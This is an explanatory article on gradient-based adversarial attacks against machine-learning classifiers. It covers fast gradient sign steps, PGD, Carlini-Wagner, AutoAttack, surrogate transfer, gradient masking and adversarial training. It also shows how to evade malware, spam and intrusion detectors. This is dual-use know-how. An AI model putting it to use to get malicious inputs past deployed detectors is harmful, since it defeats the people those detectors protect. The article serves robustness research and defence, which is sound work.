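# Gradient-based adversarial attacks: what differentiability gives the attacker, and how far non-differentiable models resist

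## What a gradient attack needs from a model

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning model is a small, deliberate change to an input that makes the model get that input wrong. For example, a spammer adds innocent words to a message until the filter passes it. A researcher changes the pixels of a photograph too slightly for a viewer to notice, and an image classifier that had labelled the photograph correctly now labels it an ostrich. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses calculus to work out how the model's error changes with each number in the input, then shifts those numbers in the direction that increases the error fastest.

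A gradient attack needs a model with a usable derivative. Neural networks have one, since standard training relies on it. A decision tree lacks one because it sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions ("is feature 7 above 0.3?"), so its output stays constant while the input moves between thresholds and jumps when the input crosses one. Some designers of security software therefore count trees as a defence.

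A taxonomy by the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces attacks on linear spam filters back to 2004 and credits two groups with independently discovering gradient search against linear models and neural networks in 2013. Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked small neural networks and support vector machines in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2013, online copy 2017). Support vector machines are an older kind of classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as possible. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues attacked deep image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013).

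### Classifiers, losses and distances

A classifier takes an input x, a list of m numbers, and returns one of k labels. For example, a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images, is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. Most classifiers compute a score for every label and return the label with the highest score. With only two labels, a classifier can compute a single score and choose the label by whether that score is above or below a threshold.

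The predicted label is always piecewise constant, in both networks and trees, because labels are discrete. A network also computes a continuous score that determines the label, and attackers differentiate that score.

More exactly, they usually differentiate the loss, a number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. A common choice is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Training lowers the loss on fixed inputs by adjusting the model's internal parameters (its weights), whereas an attacker leaves the weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss.

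Whether a change counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The perturbation r is the list of amounts that the attacker adds to x. The L∞ norm of r is the largest change to any one feature, L2 is its Euclidean length, L1 is the sum of the absolute changes, and L0 (not strictly a norm) counts how many features changed. Adding 0.01 to every pixel of an MNIST digit gives an L∞ norm of 0.01 and an L2 norm of 0.28. Adding 0.28 to a single pixel gives the same L2 norm but an L∞ norm 28 times larger. A model can therefore look robust under one norm and fragile under another, so a robustness figure means little without its norm.

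### The attacker's problem

There are two usual ways of posing it. One fixes a perturbation budget ε and looks for the worst input within it:

```
maximise   loss(x + r, y)
subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε   and   x + r a valid input
```

The other looks for the smallest change that alters the decision, the minimal perturbation:

```
minimise   ‖r‖
subject to label(x + r) ≠ label(x)   and   x + r a valid input
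```

An input fails at budget ε if its minimal perturbation is no larger than ε. The minimal perturbations of all test inputs therefore determine the model's accuracy under the best possible attack at any budget.

For a large network, it is usually impossible to compute exactly the smallest change that flips the label. Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem as finding the smallest change r, measured in L2, that produces a wrong label chosen in advance. They then solved an easier problem, minimising c·‖r‖ plus the loss measured against that wrong label, and searched over values of c to flip the label with as little distortion as possible. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) restates the same scheme with the squared length. Replacing the constraint "the label must change", which has no slope, with a loss that has one allows a standard gradient-based optimiser to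 be used. The answer would be exact if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped), but a network's loss isn't, so the size of the change found is only an upper limit on the smallest possible.

Biggio and colleagues used the budget form. Their classifier computes a score g(x), positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones, and the attacker minimizes g(x) within a maximum distance of the original file. They preferred this to stopping just across the decision boundary, because a defender could catch a file that barely crossed it by slightly adjusting the threshold.

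A comparison with random noise best shows how much gradients help the attacker. On a small MNIST network with two hidden layers, Szegedy and colleagues found perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.058 per pixel that made the network misclassify every training digit. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Every digit tried had a harmful perturbation close to it, in a direction that random sampling almost never hits.

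### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. NIST divides black-box attacks into score-based ones, where the output includes the model's confidence, and decision-based ones, where the output is only the predicted label. Real attackers often have partial knowledge, such as which features the model uses but not its weights.

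An attacker who lacks the target's gradients can train a surrogate, a differentiable model that stands in for the target, and use its gradients to compute the perturbation. The attacker then submits the perturbed input to the target. If it also fools the target, the adversarial example has transferred.

Both 2013 papers tested this. Biggio and colleagues trained surrogates on 100 PDF files labelled by the target, a fifth as many as the target had trained on, and evaded detection only slightly less often than with full knowledge of the target. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained networks on each. Minimal perturbations made for a network trained on one half fooled a network trained on the other only 5.9% of the time. Enlarging the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 raised this to 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. Transfer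 was therefore weak at the smallest distortions but became a serious threat when the attacker could use slightly larger ones.

### The input gradient and its price

The input gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each input feature, with the weights held fixed. For an MNIST digit it has 784 entries, one per pixel, and each is the rate at which the loss would change if that pixel brightened slightly.

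The obvious way to get these slopes is by finite differences. The attacker runs the model once on x. Then, for each feature in turn, the attacker raises that feature alone by a tiny amount, runs the model again, and divides the change in the loss by the change in the feature. With n features this takes n + 1 runs, which is 785 for an MNIST digit and 150,529 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph. The result is also inexact. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's work, points out that a very small step magnifies rounding error and a larger one misses the curvature.

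Backpropagation gets all the slopes in one sweep. Take the network that Biggio and colleagues differentiated by hand, with one hidden layer and the S-shaped sigmoid function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) at each unit. Running forward, hidden unit k forms a weighted sum of the inputs with weights v and squashes it to a value δ_k. The output unit forms a weighted sum of the δ_k with weights w and squashes that to the score g. The chain rule then gives the slope of g along input i:

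```
∂g/∂x_i = g(1 − g) · Σ_k  w_k · δ_k(1 − δ_k) · v_ki
```

The attacker already has the weights, and the forward run has produced every other quantity on the right-hand side. The attacker computes g(1 − g) once, multiplies it by w_k·δ_k(1 − δ_k) for each hidden unit, and then, for each input, multiplies these products by the matching weights in v and adds the results. This last step gives the slopes for all the inputs and takes about as much arithmetic as the first layer did in the forward run. In deeper networks, the same steps repeat layer by layer. Training uses the same backward pass to find the slopes for the weights, and the attacker continues it to the input.

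The amount of computation needed for the gradient hardly depends on the number of features. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the whole computation at less than six times the operations of evaluating the function, and typically two to three times. For the photograph above, that means the equivalent of about three runs of the network instead of more than 150,000. The main extra requirement is memory, because the backward sweep needs the intermediate values from the forward run.

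### Kinks and flat regions

The sigmoid is smooth, meaning that it has a slope everywhere and the slope changes gradually. Most modern networks use simpler functions, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which returns max(0, t). Its slope is 0 for negative t and 1 for positive t. At zero it has a kink and no single slope. A score built only from ReLUs and weighted sums is piecewise linear, so its graph is made of flat pieces, tilted at various angles, that meet at creases. A piecewise-constant function divides the input space into cells and takes one fixed value in each, so its slope is zero inside a cell and undefined on the boundaries between cells. Decision trees are piecewise constant, and so are random forests, which average many trees.

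Kinks do not stop an attacker. They occupy a vanishing share of the input space, so an input almost never sits on one, and if it does, the software uses an agreed value such as 0 for the derivative. In *On the complexity of nonsmooth automatic differentiation*, Bolte, Boustany and colleagues (2022) proved that this practice returns the true gradient almost everywhere. For programs built from ReLUs and ordinary arithmetic, they proved that it takes at most five times as much computation as evaluating the program once, whatever the number of inputs. They also proved that deciding whether such a program has a derivative at a given point is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist, but an attacker never has to decide this.

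A long step can still go wrong if it crosses a kink, because the slope at the starting point no longer holds on the far side. To measure this effect, Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, replaced the kinked parts with smooth substitutes in the backward sweep and attacked the surviving inputs again. Accuracy under attack generally changed by about one percentage point. The largest drop was in a 28-layer network reading house numbers, where accuracy under the fast gradient sign method, an attack that takes one large step, fell from 49.74% to 39.69%. Under an attack that took many small steps, the same network's accuracy fell only from 4.06% to 3.79%, so an attacker can mostly avoid the problem by taking smaller steps.

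Flat regions can hinder a gradient attack even when the network is differentiable. When a network is very confident in the right label, its cross-entropy loss can be so close to zero that rounding in the computer's arithmetic leaves no useful gradient. Lee and Chandrakasan measured the loss against the second most likely label instead, which made the loss large again and restored the gradient. On one 50-layer network, this cut accuracy under the one-step attack from 19.78% to 3.36%. On a small network with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, it cut accuracy under the many-step attack from 6.26% to 0.10%. The networks themselves were unchanged, so the higher figures had overstated their robustness.

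Biggio and colleagues had encountered this problem in 2013. Their detectors counted keywords in PDF files, and the attacker could add keywords but not remove them. Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, but the neural networks seemed much more robust. This was because the factor g(1 − g) in the formula above shrinks towards zero as the score nears 0 or 1. For most malicious files, the search stopped after a few steps because there was too little slope to follow. When the researchers added a second term to the objective, which rewarded resemblance to known legitimate files and still had a slope in those regions, evasion of the neural networks rose markedly.

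### Two models with the same weak point

Two models each take a single number x and answer "yes" when their output is at least 0.5. Model A outputs σ(20(x − 0.5)), a steep S-curve. Model B outputs 1 when x is at least 0.5, and 0 otherwise. They give the same answer for every x.

| At x = 0.4 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.119 | 0 |
| Slope of the output | 2.1 | 0 |
| Smallest change that flips the answer | 0.1 | 0.1 |

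A harmful small change exists for both models, because its existence depends only on the decision boundary, which is the same for both. But an attacker can use the gradient to find it only in Model A. Model A's slope is positive, so the attacker raises x, and a step of 0.1 reaches the boundary. Model B's slope is zero, which gives the attacker no direction in which to move x.

Without a gradient, an attacker can find the change that fools model B in two queries, by trying 0.3 and then 0.5, which flips the answer. A white-box attacker needs no queries, because the threshold can be read from the model. An attacker who has model A can use it as a surrogate, taking its gradient at 0.4, stepping to 0.5 and submitting the result to model B, where it works equally well. But these methods look easier here than they usually are, because the input has only one feature. With 784 features, there are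 1,568 ways to push a single feature up or down, and 2^784 ways to push all of them at once. Smarter searches need fewer tries, but how many fewer varies from model to model. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attacker needs a slope that is large enough to compute and points towards the boundary. Differentiability doesn't guarantee this, so it doesn't fully explain the difference between the two models. If the 20 in model A were 2,000, the function would still be smooth everywhere, but its slope at x = 0.4 would be around 10^−84, which ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

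### The claim in two readings

Saying that non-differentiable models resist gradient attacks can mean that they block the gradient computation. For a piecewise-constant model, this is true more or less by definition. *Soft Learning* (2026) states it as a theorem: the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the standard gradient attacks receive no signal. The theorem also guarantees an unchanged prediction, but only when ε is too small to move the input out of its region of constant output, which assumes that no boundary is within reach. The paper acknowledges that surrogates and queries remain possible threats. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a design for detecting network intrusions, relies on blocked gradients when it adds two kinds of boosted trees to its pool of classifiers, on the ground that attack directions computed against them are "largely uninformative".

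The statement can also mean that these models are harder to fool by any method. A zero gradient is no evidence for this, because it doesn't show where the decision boundaries lie or what it takes to reach them. *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest* reports that a hybrid of a neural network and a random forest defends completely against white-box attacks. But the paper starts from the premise that most adversarial examples come from gradient-based methods, and such an attack would fail on the hybrid even if small changes to the input could fool it.

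Better evidence comes from running the same gradient-free search against both kinds of model. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) did this with network intrusion detectors, using a query attack that alters one feature at a time. At a budget of 0.5, the attack cut one neural network's detection rate to 18.7%, while tree ensembles still detected about 99% of malicious traffic. The search used no gradients, so the trees' lack of a gradient cannot explain the gap. The result surprised the researchers because earlier attacks designed for tree ensembles had succeeded. Biggio and colleagues already thought in 2013 that their attack would extend to decision trees, with a search heuristic in place of the gradient.

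## One gradient step on an image classifier

Szegedy and colleagues ran an optimiser on every image they attacked, repeating it for several values of c. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) found in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that one gradient was often enough. Their fast gradient sign method computes the input gradient once and moves every pixel by the same amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Many later attacks refine this step, and the main defence for neural networks reuses it during training.

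### Why the step keeps only the signs

For a small perturbation r, a straight-line estimate (the first-order expansion) comes close to the true loss:

```
loss(x + r) ≈ loss(x) + g_1·r_1 + g_2·r_2 + … + g_m·r_m
```

Here g_i is the slope of the loss along pixel i. Under an L∞ budget, each r_i can take any value between −ε and ε, whatever the other pixels do. The attacker can therefore maximise each term separately, by choosing +ε where the slope is positive and −ε where it is negative:

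```
r = ε · sign(g)
estimated rise in the loss = ε · (|g_1| + |g_2| + … + |g_m|)
```

The sign step moves a pixel with a tiny slope as far as one with a steep slope, because the L∞ limit applies to each pixel separately. Suppose an image has two pixels with slopes 3 and −0.1, and ε is 0.1. The sign step raises the estimated loss by 0.31. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled to the same limit, hardly moves the second pixel and raises the estimated loss by 0.300. The difference is trivial for two pixels but can be large for thousands. An L2 limit applies to the combined size of all the pixel changes, so the best step under L2 is proportional to the gradient.

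Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on GoogLeNet, a deep network that sorts photographs from the large ImageNet collection into 1,000 categories. They used ε = 0.007, about one brightness level out of the 256 in an ordinary image file. This imperceptible change made GoogLeNet return a different label.

"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, with pixels scaled between 0 and 1. People can still read the altered digits easily, because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to black or white. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% of the altered test digits. Its average confidence in these wrong answers (the probability it assigned to them) was 97.6%. A much simpler classifier with a single layer of weighted sums misclassified 99.9%, with an average confidence of 79.3%.

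Logistic regression puts one weighted sum through a sigmoid. That sum is exactly linear in the input, so the sign step is the worst possible perturbation within the budget. One such model, trained to tell 3s from 7s, had an error rate of 1.6% on unaltered images and 99% after a sign step with ε = 0.25.

### Why noise does so little

The damage comes from small changes to many pixels whose effects add up. Suppose a linear score has 784 weights, one per MNIST pixel, each equal to +0.01 or −0.01. An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.1 can move every pixel by 0.1 in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by 0.001 per pixel, or 0.784 in total. If a coin flip decides the direction for each pixel instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and their sum typically has a size of 0.001 × √784, or 0.028.

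Both perturbations have an L∞ norm of 0.1 and an L2 norm of 2.8, but the aligned one moves the score 28 times as far. This ratio is the square root of the number of pixels, 784, so it grows with image size. If the score starts 0.2 above the threshold, an aligned step crosses it at ε ≈ 0.026. A random sign pattern with ε = 0.1 crosses it about once in two trillion tries, so the classifier would seem stable if tested only with noise.

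Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) measured the same contrast in trained networks in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*. They trained a separate convolutional network for each of several pairs of classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes. A gradient attack succeeded on about 90% of the test images. For each successfully attacked image, they drew 2,000 random perturbations no longer than a fixed multiple of the attack's length.

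| Largest random perturbation, relative to the attack | Share of vulnerable images that any of the 2,000 fooled |
|---|---|
| 2 times as long | 0.17% |
| 5 times as long | 2.57% |
| 10 times as long | 40.57% |

On ImageNet, where each image has 49 times as many input features, random perturbations ten times as long fooled a standard 50-layer network on only 2.5% of the vulnerable images. This fits the theory of Sutton and colleagues, who prove that near a flat decision boundary, the chance that a random perturbation crosses it shrinks exponentially as the number of input features grows.

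But the 40.57% doesn't fit a flat boundary. With 3,072 numbers per image, a random perturbation ten times as long as the distance to the boundary typically moves the image less than a fifth of the way there. If the boundary were flat, 2,000 tries per image should succeed on about 3 images in 100,000. Either the boundaries curve towards the images, or the gradient attack missed much shorter perturbations. The weighted sum explains why noise is much weaker than an aligned step, but it doesn't fully describe a real network.

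### Many small steps

The straight-line estimate gets worse with distance. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore takes many short steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Aleksander Madry and colleagues made it the standard attack in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where they describe the fast gradient sign method as a one-step version of the same search. Starting from the original image or a random point near it, the attacker repeats:

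```
x_next = clip( x_now + α · sign(gradient at x_now) )
```

The clip (the "projection") pulls each pixel back to within ε of its original value and within the valid range. A common setting is ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps. At these values, a pixel whose slope keeps the same sign reaches its limit after four steps and stays there. The remaining steps adjust the pixels whose slopes changed sign.

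The one-step attack works well only if the slopes at the original image still roughly hold at a distance of ε. PGD recomputes the slopes at each step, so they need to hold only over the much shorter distance α. This is why Lee and Chandrakasan's 28-layer network was far less accurate under many small steps than under one large step. But PGD can't move without a usable slope, and it can end at a local peak of the loss where the network still labels the image correctly.

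A smooth loss surface makes this search more reliable. Suppose the gradient changes by at most β times the distance moved, measured in L2. Then a step of η·g raises the loss by at least

```
η · ‖g‖² · (1 − βη/2)
```

which is positive whenever η is below 2/β. The smaller β is, the longer the steps the attacker can safely take. However, smoothness says nothing about how steep the surface is. A loss can be perfectly smooth and so nearly level that no step within the budget changes the label.

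### Looking for the smallest change

The attack that Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner introduced in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* looks for the smallest perturbation instead of the most damaging one within a budget. The attacker picks a wrong label t and solves

```
minimise   ‖x' − x‖₂² + c · f(x')
where      f(x') = max( highest score among the other labels − score of t,  −κ )
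```

The scores are the network's logits, its raw outputs before they become probabilities. With κ = 0, f measures how far t's score is below the leading label's, and it reaches zero when the two are equal. After that only the distance term matters, so the optimiser moves the image back towards the original. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) identifies this as the advantage over the cross-entropy that Szegedy and colleagues used. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the optimiser can keep lowering it by enlarging the perturbation to gain extra confidence in t. An attacker who wants that extra confidence can set κ above zero.

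If c is too small, the optimiser leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the image changes more than necessary. The implementation in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) finds a suitable c by binary search. The attacker also writes each pixel as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimises w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixels stay between 0 and 1 without clipping.

This attack needs logits with a usable slope all the way to the decision boundary. It can work even when a network is so confident that its probabilities have no usable slope.

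### AutoAttack

A researcher who tests a defence with PGD has to choose a loss, a step size and a number of steps, and a bad choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack (2020) to remove those choices. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. According to *LipShiFT* (2025), two are versions of PGD that need no step-size setting, one minimises the perturbation, and the fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model.

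The two PGD versions are called APGD. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), the idea came from line search, an older technique in which an optimiser adjusts its step length as it runs. APGD starts with large steps to explore the region. At set checkpoints, it checks how often recent steps raised the loss. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

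One version uses cross-entropy. The other uses a rescaled loss called the difference of logits ratio:

```
loss = − (score of correct label − highest other score)
         ÷ (highest score − third-highest score)
```

The division cancels the overall scale of the scores. If the correct label has a logit of 10 and two others have 4 and 2, the rescaled loss is −6/8, or −0.75. Multiplying the network's last layer by 100 changes the logits to 1,000, 400 and 200 but leaves the rescaled loss at −0.75. The cross-entropy falls from about 0.003 to a number so small that the computer rounds it to zero, along with its gradient. The formula uses the third-highest score because dividing by the gap between the top two would give −1 for every correctly classified image, so the gradient would be zero.

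The APGD attacks still need a slope in the logits, but Square Attack doesn't, so it gives the evaluation some protection against gradient masking. A model's AutoAttack score is still only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* presents an attack that temporarily lets the search exceed the perturbation budget, then brings it back within the limit. Across 105 robust models, this attack had a higher success rate than AutoAttack and took far less computation.

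### Are networks too linear?

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples come from the near-linearity of deep networks, not from their extreme nonlinearity, as researchers had suggested before 2014. Designers choose units such as ReLU and maxout because nearly linear networks are easy to train. In such a network, many tiny aligned changes add up, as they do in the weighted sum above.

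"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports three results that support a linear explanation of the attack's success. The attack was derived from a linear estimate, yet it worked on deep networks. Along the attack direction, a maxout network's scores were visibly piecewise linear, and the wrong labels persisted over a wide range of ε instead of appearing in small pockets. The attack also raised the error rate of a shallow RBF network, a strongly nonlinear model that is confident only near stored centres, to 55.4%, but the network's average confidence in its mistakes was just 1.2%.

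Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the claim directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*. A ReLU network is exactly linear until one of its units switches on or off, and every point where this happens on a straight line between two images can be calculated, layer by layer. Sotoudeh and Thakur drew lines from test images to versions that the fast gradient sign method had altered and the network misclassified. They counted the linear pieces per unit of distance and did the same for random perturbations of the same size, to compare the two.

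The line from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of the network's linear pieces, usually more than a random line did, so the network was not linear between the two images. In one set of experiments on normally trained networks, the median ratio of pieces crossed by the adversarial line to pieces crossed by a random line was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76. The gradients along the adversarial line also differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average.

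Sotoudeh and Thakur conclude that the basic assumption of the linear explanation is false. They are right about the strict version, in which the image and its adversarial example share one linear piece, but the attack can succeed without that. The total rise in the loss equals the average slope in the direction of the step multiplied by the step's length. If the gradient kept its direction and grew to four times its length, it would differ from the original by 300%, and the step would raise the loss more than the linear estimate predicted. An attacker needs the slopes along the line to agree in direction well enough that the loss rises more than it falls. Every line in this experiment ended in a misclassification.

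The same paper also found that networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces for the same change in input. They were more linear than ordinary networks and also more robust, which is harder to reconcile with the phrase "too linear". The formula for the sign step suggests how a network can be both. The estimated damage is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, so a linear function with small slopes is hard to attack. If the weights in the 784-pixel example were 0.001 instead of 0.01, the aligned step would move the score by only 0.078. The linear explanation still holds in that many small slopes can add up to a large change, as long as they don't shrink too fast as the number of inputs grows.

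### Flatness over weights is something else

"Flat" is also used in a different debate, about a network's weights. Training ends at a flat minimum if small changes to the weights barely affect the loss on fixed inputs. Some researchers hoped that such networks would also resist small changes to the inputs. This is plausible for a linear model because making the input 1% larger has the same effect on the output as making the weights 1% larger.

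Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, worked out how far this carries over to deep networks. For the weights w of the last layer, they derived a measure of sharpness, the opposite of flatness:

```
sharpness = ‖w‖² · Σ_j p_j(1 − p_j) · Σ_i φ_i²
```

p_j is the probability that the network assigns to label j, and the φ_i are the features that feed into the last layer. The middle factor depends only on the network's confidence, not on whether it is right. With two labels, the factor is 0.5 when the network is undecided and about 0.002 when it is 99.9% sure. The paper proves that if sharpness is low at an input, the loss is nearly constant within some distance of that input. That distance stops growing even as sharpness falls to zero.

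One experiment multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. In the paper's model, this multiplies every logit by the same factor, so the labels, decision boundaries and minimal perturbations don't change. The loss surface, however, changed greatly. With a factor of 50, the loss stayed almost constant along the path of an attack and then suddenly rose sharply. Anyone judging robustness by how little the loss changed near the image would have rated this network far more robust than the original. AutoAttack's rescaled loss would have been the same for both networks.

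During a PGD attack on an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, sharpness rose to a peak at the decision boundary, where the network was least certain, and then fell almost to zero while the loss stayed high. The adversarial examples ended up in flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence.

### Training on the attacker's gradients

Adversarial training uses the attack as part of the training procedure. In the form that Madry and colleagues made standard, the goal is

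```
minimise over the weights:   Σ_i   max   loss(x_i + r, y_i)
                                 ‖r‖ ≤ ε
```

For each batch of training images, the trainer first runs PGD against the current network to approximate the inner maximum, then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Backpropagation computes the input gradients for PGD and the weight gradients for the update. With ten PGD steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

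Goodfellow and colleagues had trained with the one-step attack, which requires less computation, and given equal weight to original and altered images. This cut their maxout network's error rate on fast gradient sign examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network was still overconfident, with an average confidence of 81.4% in its remaining mistakes. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on images with random noise of the same maximum size. Its error rate under attack was 86.2% when the training noise moved every pixel by exactly ε, and 90.4% when the noise could take any value up to ε. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so training on it exposes the network to few perturbations like those an attacker would use.

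One-step training can suffer from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns partway through training to resist the single step but loses its resistance to PGD. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that a strong fast method collapsed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, none of four runs collapsed, and an 18-layer network reached 50.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Multi-step training still did better, but it took several times as much computation.

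The usual benchmark for comparing defences is RobustBench, a public leaderboard that scores models with AutoAttack. For CIFAR-10, its main limit on the perturbation is ε = 8/255 in L∞, or about 3% of the brightness range. As of April 2026, it listed a robust accuracy of 0.0% for a normally trained network and 44.04% for Madry and colleagues' network.

Much of the progress since then has come from training on more images, which researchers generate with diffusion models. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a score of 55.27% for ordinary adversarial training without synthetic images. A similar network scored 63.35% with one million synthetic images, and 67.31% with 20 million and longer training. The paper's own method also trains the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features. This raised the score of a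 vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, from 71.31% to 72.03%.

Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained the top-ranked network on RobustBench using 300 million synthetic images, and it reached 73.71%. Adding MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, seemed to raise this to 75.28%. But when attackers replaced the add-on's slope with a usable one, the figure fell to 73.10%, slightly below the score without MeanSparse. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher score of 74.97% for a large vision transformer trained for 10,000 passes through the data. No later attack is known to have reduced that score.

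| CIFAR-10, L∞, ε = 8/255 | Accuracy on original images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Madry and colleagues, PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

Even the best of these networks therefore fails on about a quarter of the test images at a budget that leaves most images easy for people to recognise. However, perfect robustness may not be possible at this budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a finding that robust accuracy levels off near 90% as models and datasets grow, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. Accuracy also depends heavily on the budget, and the vision transformer's score rose from 72.03% to 91.74% when Huang and colleagues reduced ε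 to 2/255.

Making a model robust usually reduces its accuracy on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 96 of the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the leaderboard at this budget with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design. The robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

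## Hidden layers in networks with random weights

A hidden layer is a layer of units between a network's input and its output. Deep networks have many, which might make them vulnerable to adversarial attacks, because each layer could magnify a small change passed on by the layer before. The MNIST results above cast some doubt on this explanation, because the sign step fooled the classifier with no hidden layers even more often than the maxout network. But both models had learned from data, in different ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hidden layers.

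Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so an untrained network's weaknesses can't come from the data or the training. Since its outputs aren't correct to begin with, theorists call a perturbation adversarial if it flips the sign of the output and is much shorter than the input. Between 2020 and 2026 they proved that, for many kinds of random network, any given input almost always has such a perturbation, and that one gradient step usually finds it. The perturbation is about as long as the one that flips the sign of a random linear function, which has no hidden layers.

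### The argument for one hidden layer

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied a network with d inputs and k hidden units:

```
f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ_l  a_l · ψ(w_l · x)
```

Here ψ is the activation function, and each a_l is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The entries of each weight vector w_l are random with variance 1/d, so w_l has length about 1. The input x has length √d, so a typical feature has size about 1.

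With this scaling, everything that matters to the attacker stays near 1, however large d and k are:

- Each weighted sum w_l · x adds d products with random signs and a typical size of 1/√d, so it comes to about 1.
- The output adds k terms with random signs and a typical size of 1/√k, so it is also about 1.
- The gradient adds k vectors, each about 1/√k long and pointing in a nearly random direction, so its length is about 1 too.

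A step against the gradient changes the output by roughly the step's length times the gradient's length. A step of length about 1 is therefore enough to flip the output's sign, while the input has length √d.

Suppose d is 10,000, so the input has length 100. In a wide ReLU network, the typical output and the length of the gradient are both about 0.71. If the gradient stayed constant, a step of length 1 would flip the output's sign with a probability of about 68%, a step of length 2 with 95%, and a step of length 3, which is only 3% of the input's length, with 99.7%. A step of length 3 in a random direction would typically change the output by only 0.02.

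A random linear function w · x gives almost the same numbers, because its output is also about 1 and its gradient, w, has length 1. Daniely and Mehalel (2026) use this function as their benchmark in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*. Flipping its sign takes a perturbation of order ‖x‖/√d, which they regard as essentially the shortest possible. So adding a random hidden layer leaves the distance to the boundary roughly unchanged.

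### Why one step is enough

The argument works only if the gradient changes little over the length of the step. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, start from an inequality that holds for any step u:

```
error of the linear estimate
   ≤  ‖u‖ · (largest change in the gradient within distance ‖u‖ of x)
```

If that change is much smaller than the gradient itself, the linear estimate is good enough and the sign flips.

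For smooth activations, Bubeck and colleagues show that the gradient changes by about 1/√d per unit of distance, ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 10,000, it changes by about 0.03 over a step of length 3, while its length is close to 1. The network is therefore almost linear at distances well below √d. It can be very complicated further out, but the attacker doesn't need to go that far.

The gradient of a ReLU network has no such rate of change, because it jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. Bartlett and colleagues instead require only that the jumps add up to a small change. Each of the many units contributes a small part of the gradient, and a unit switches only if its weighted sum is close enough to zero for the step to change its sign. With 10,000-dimensional inputs, a step of length 3 chosen independently of the weights switches about 1% of the units in the first layer.

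An attacker looks at the weights, so the proof has to hold for every point in a ball around x. It covers the ball with a fine grid, bounds the change in the gradient at every grid point, and shows that few units switch on or off between a grid point and the points near it.

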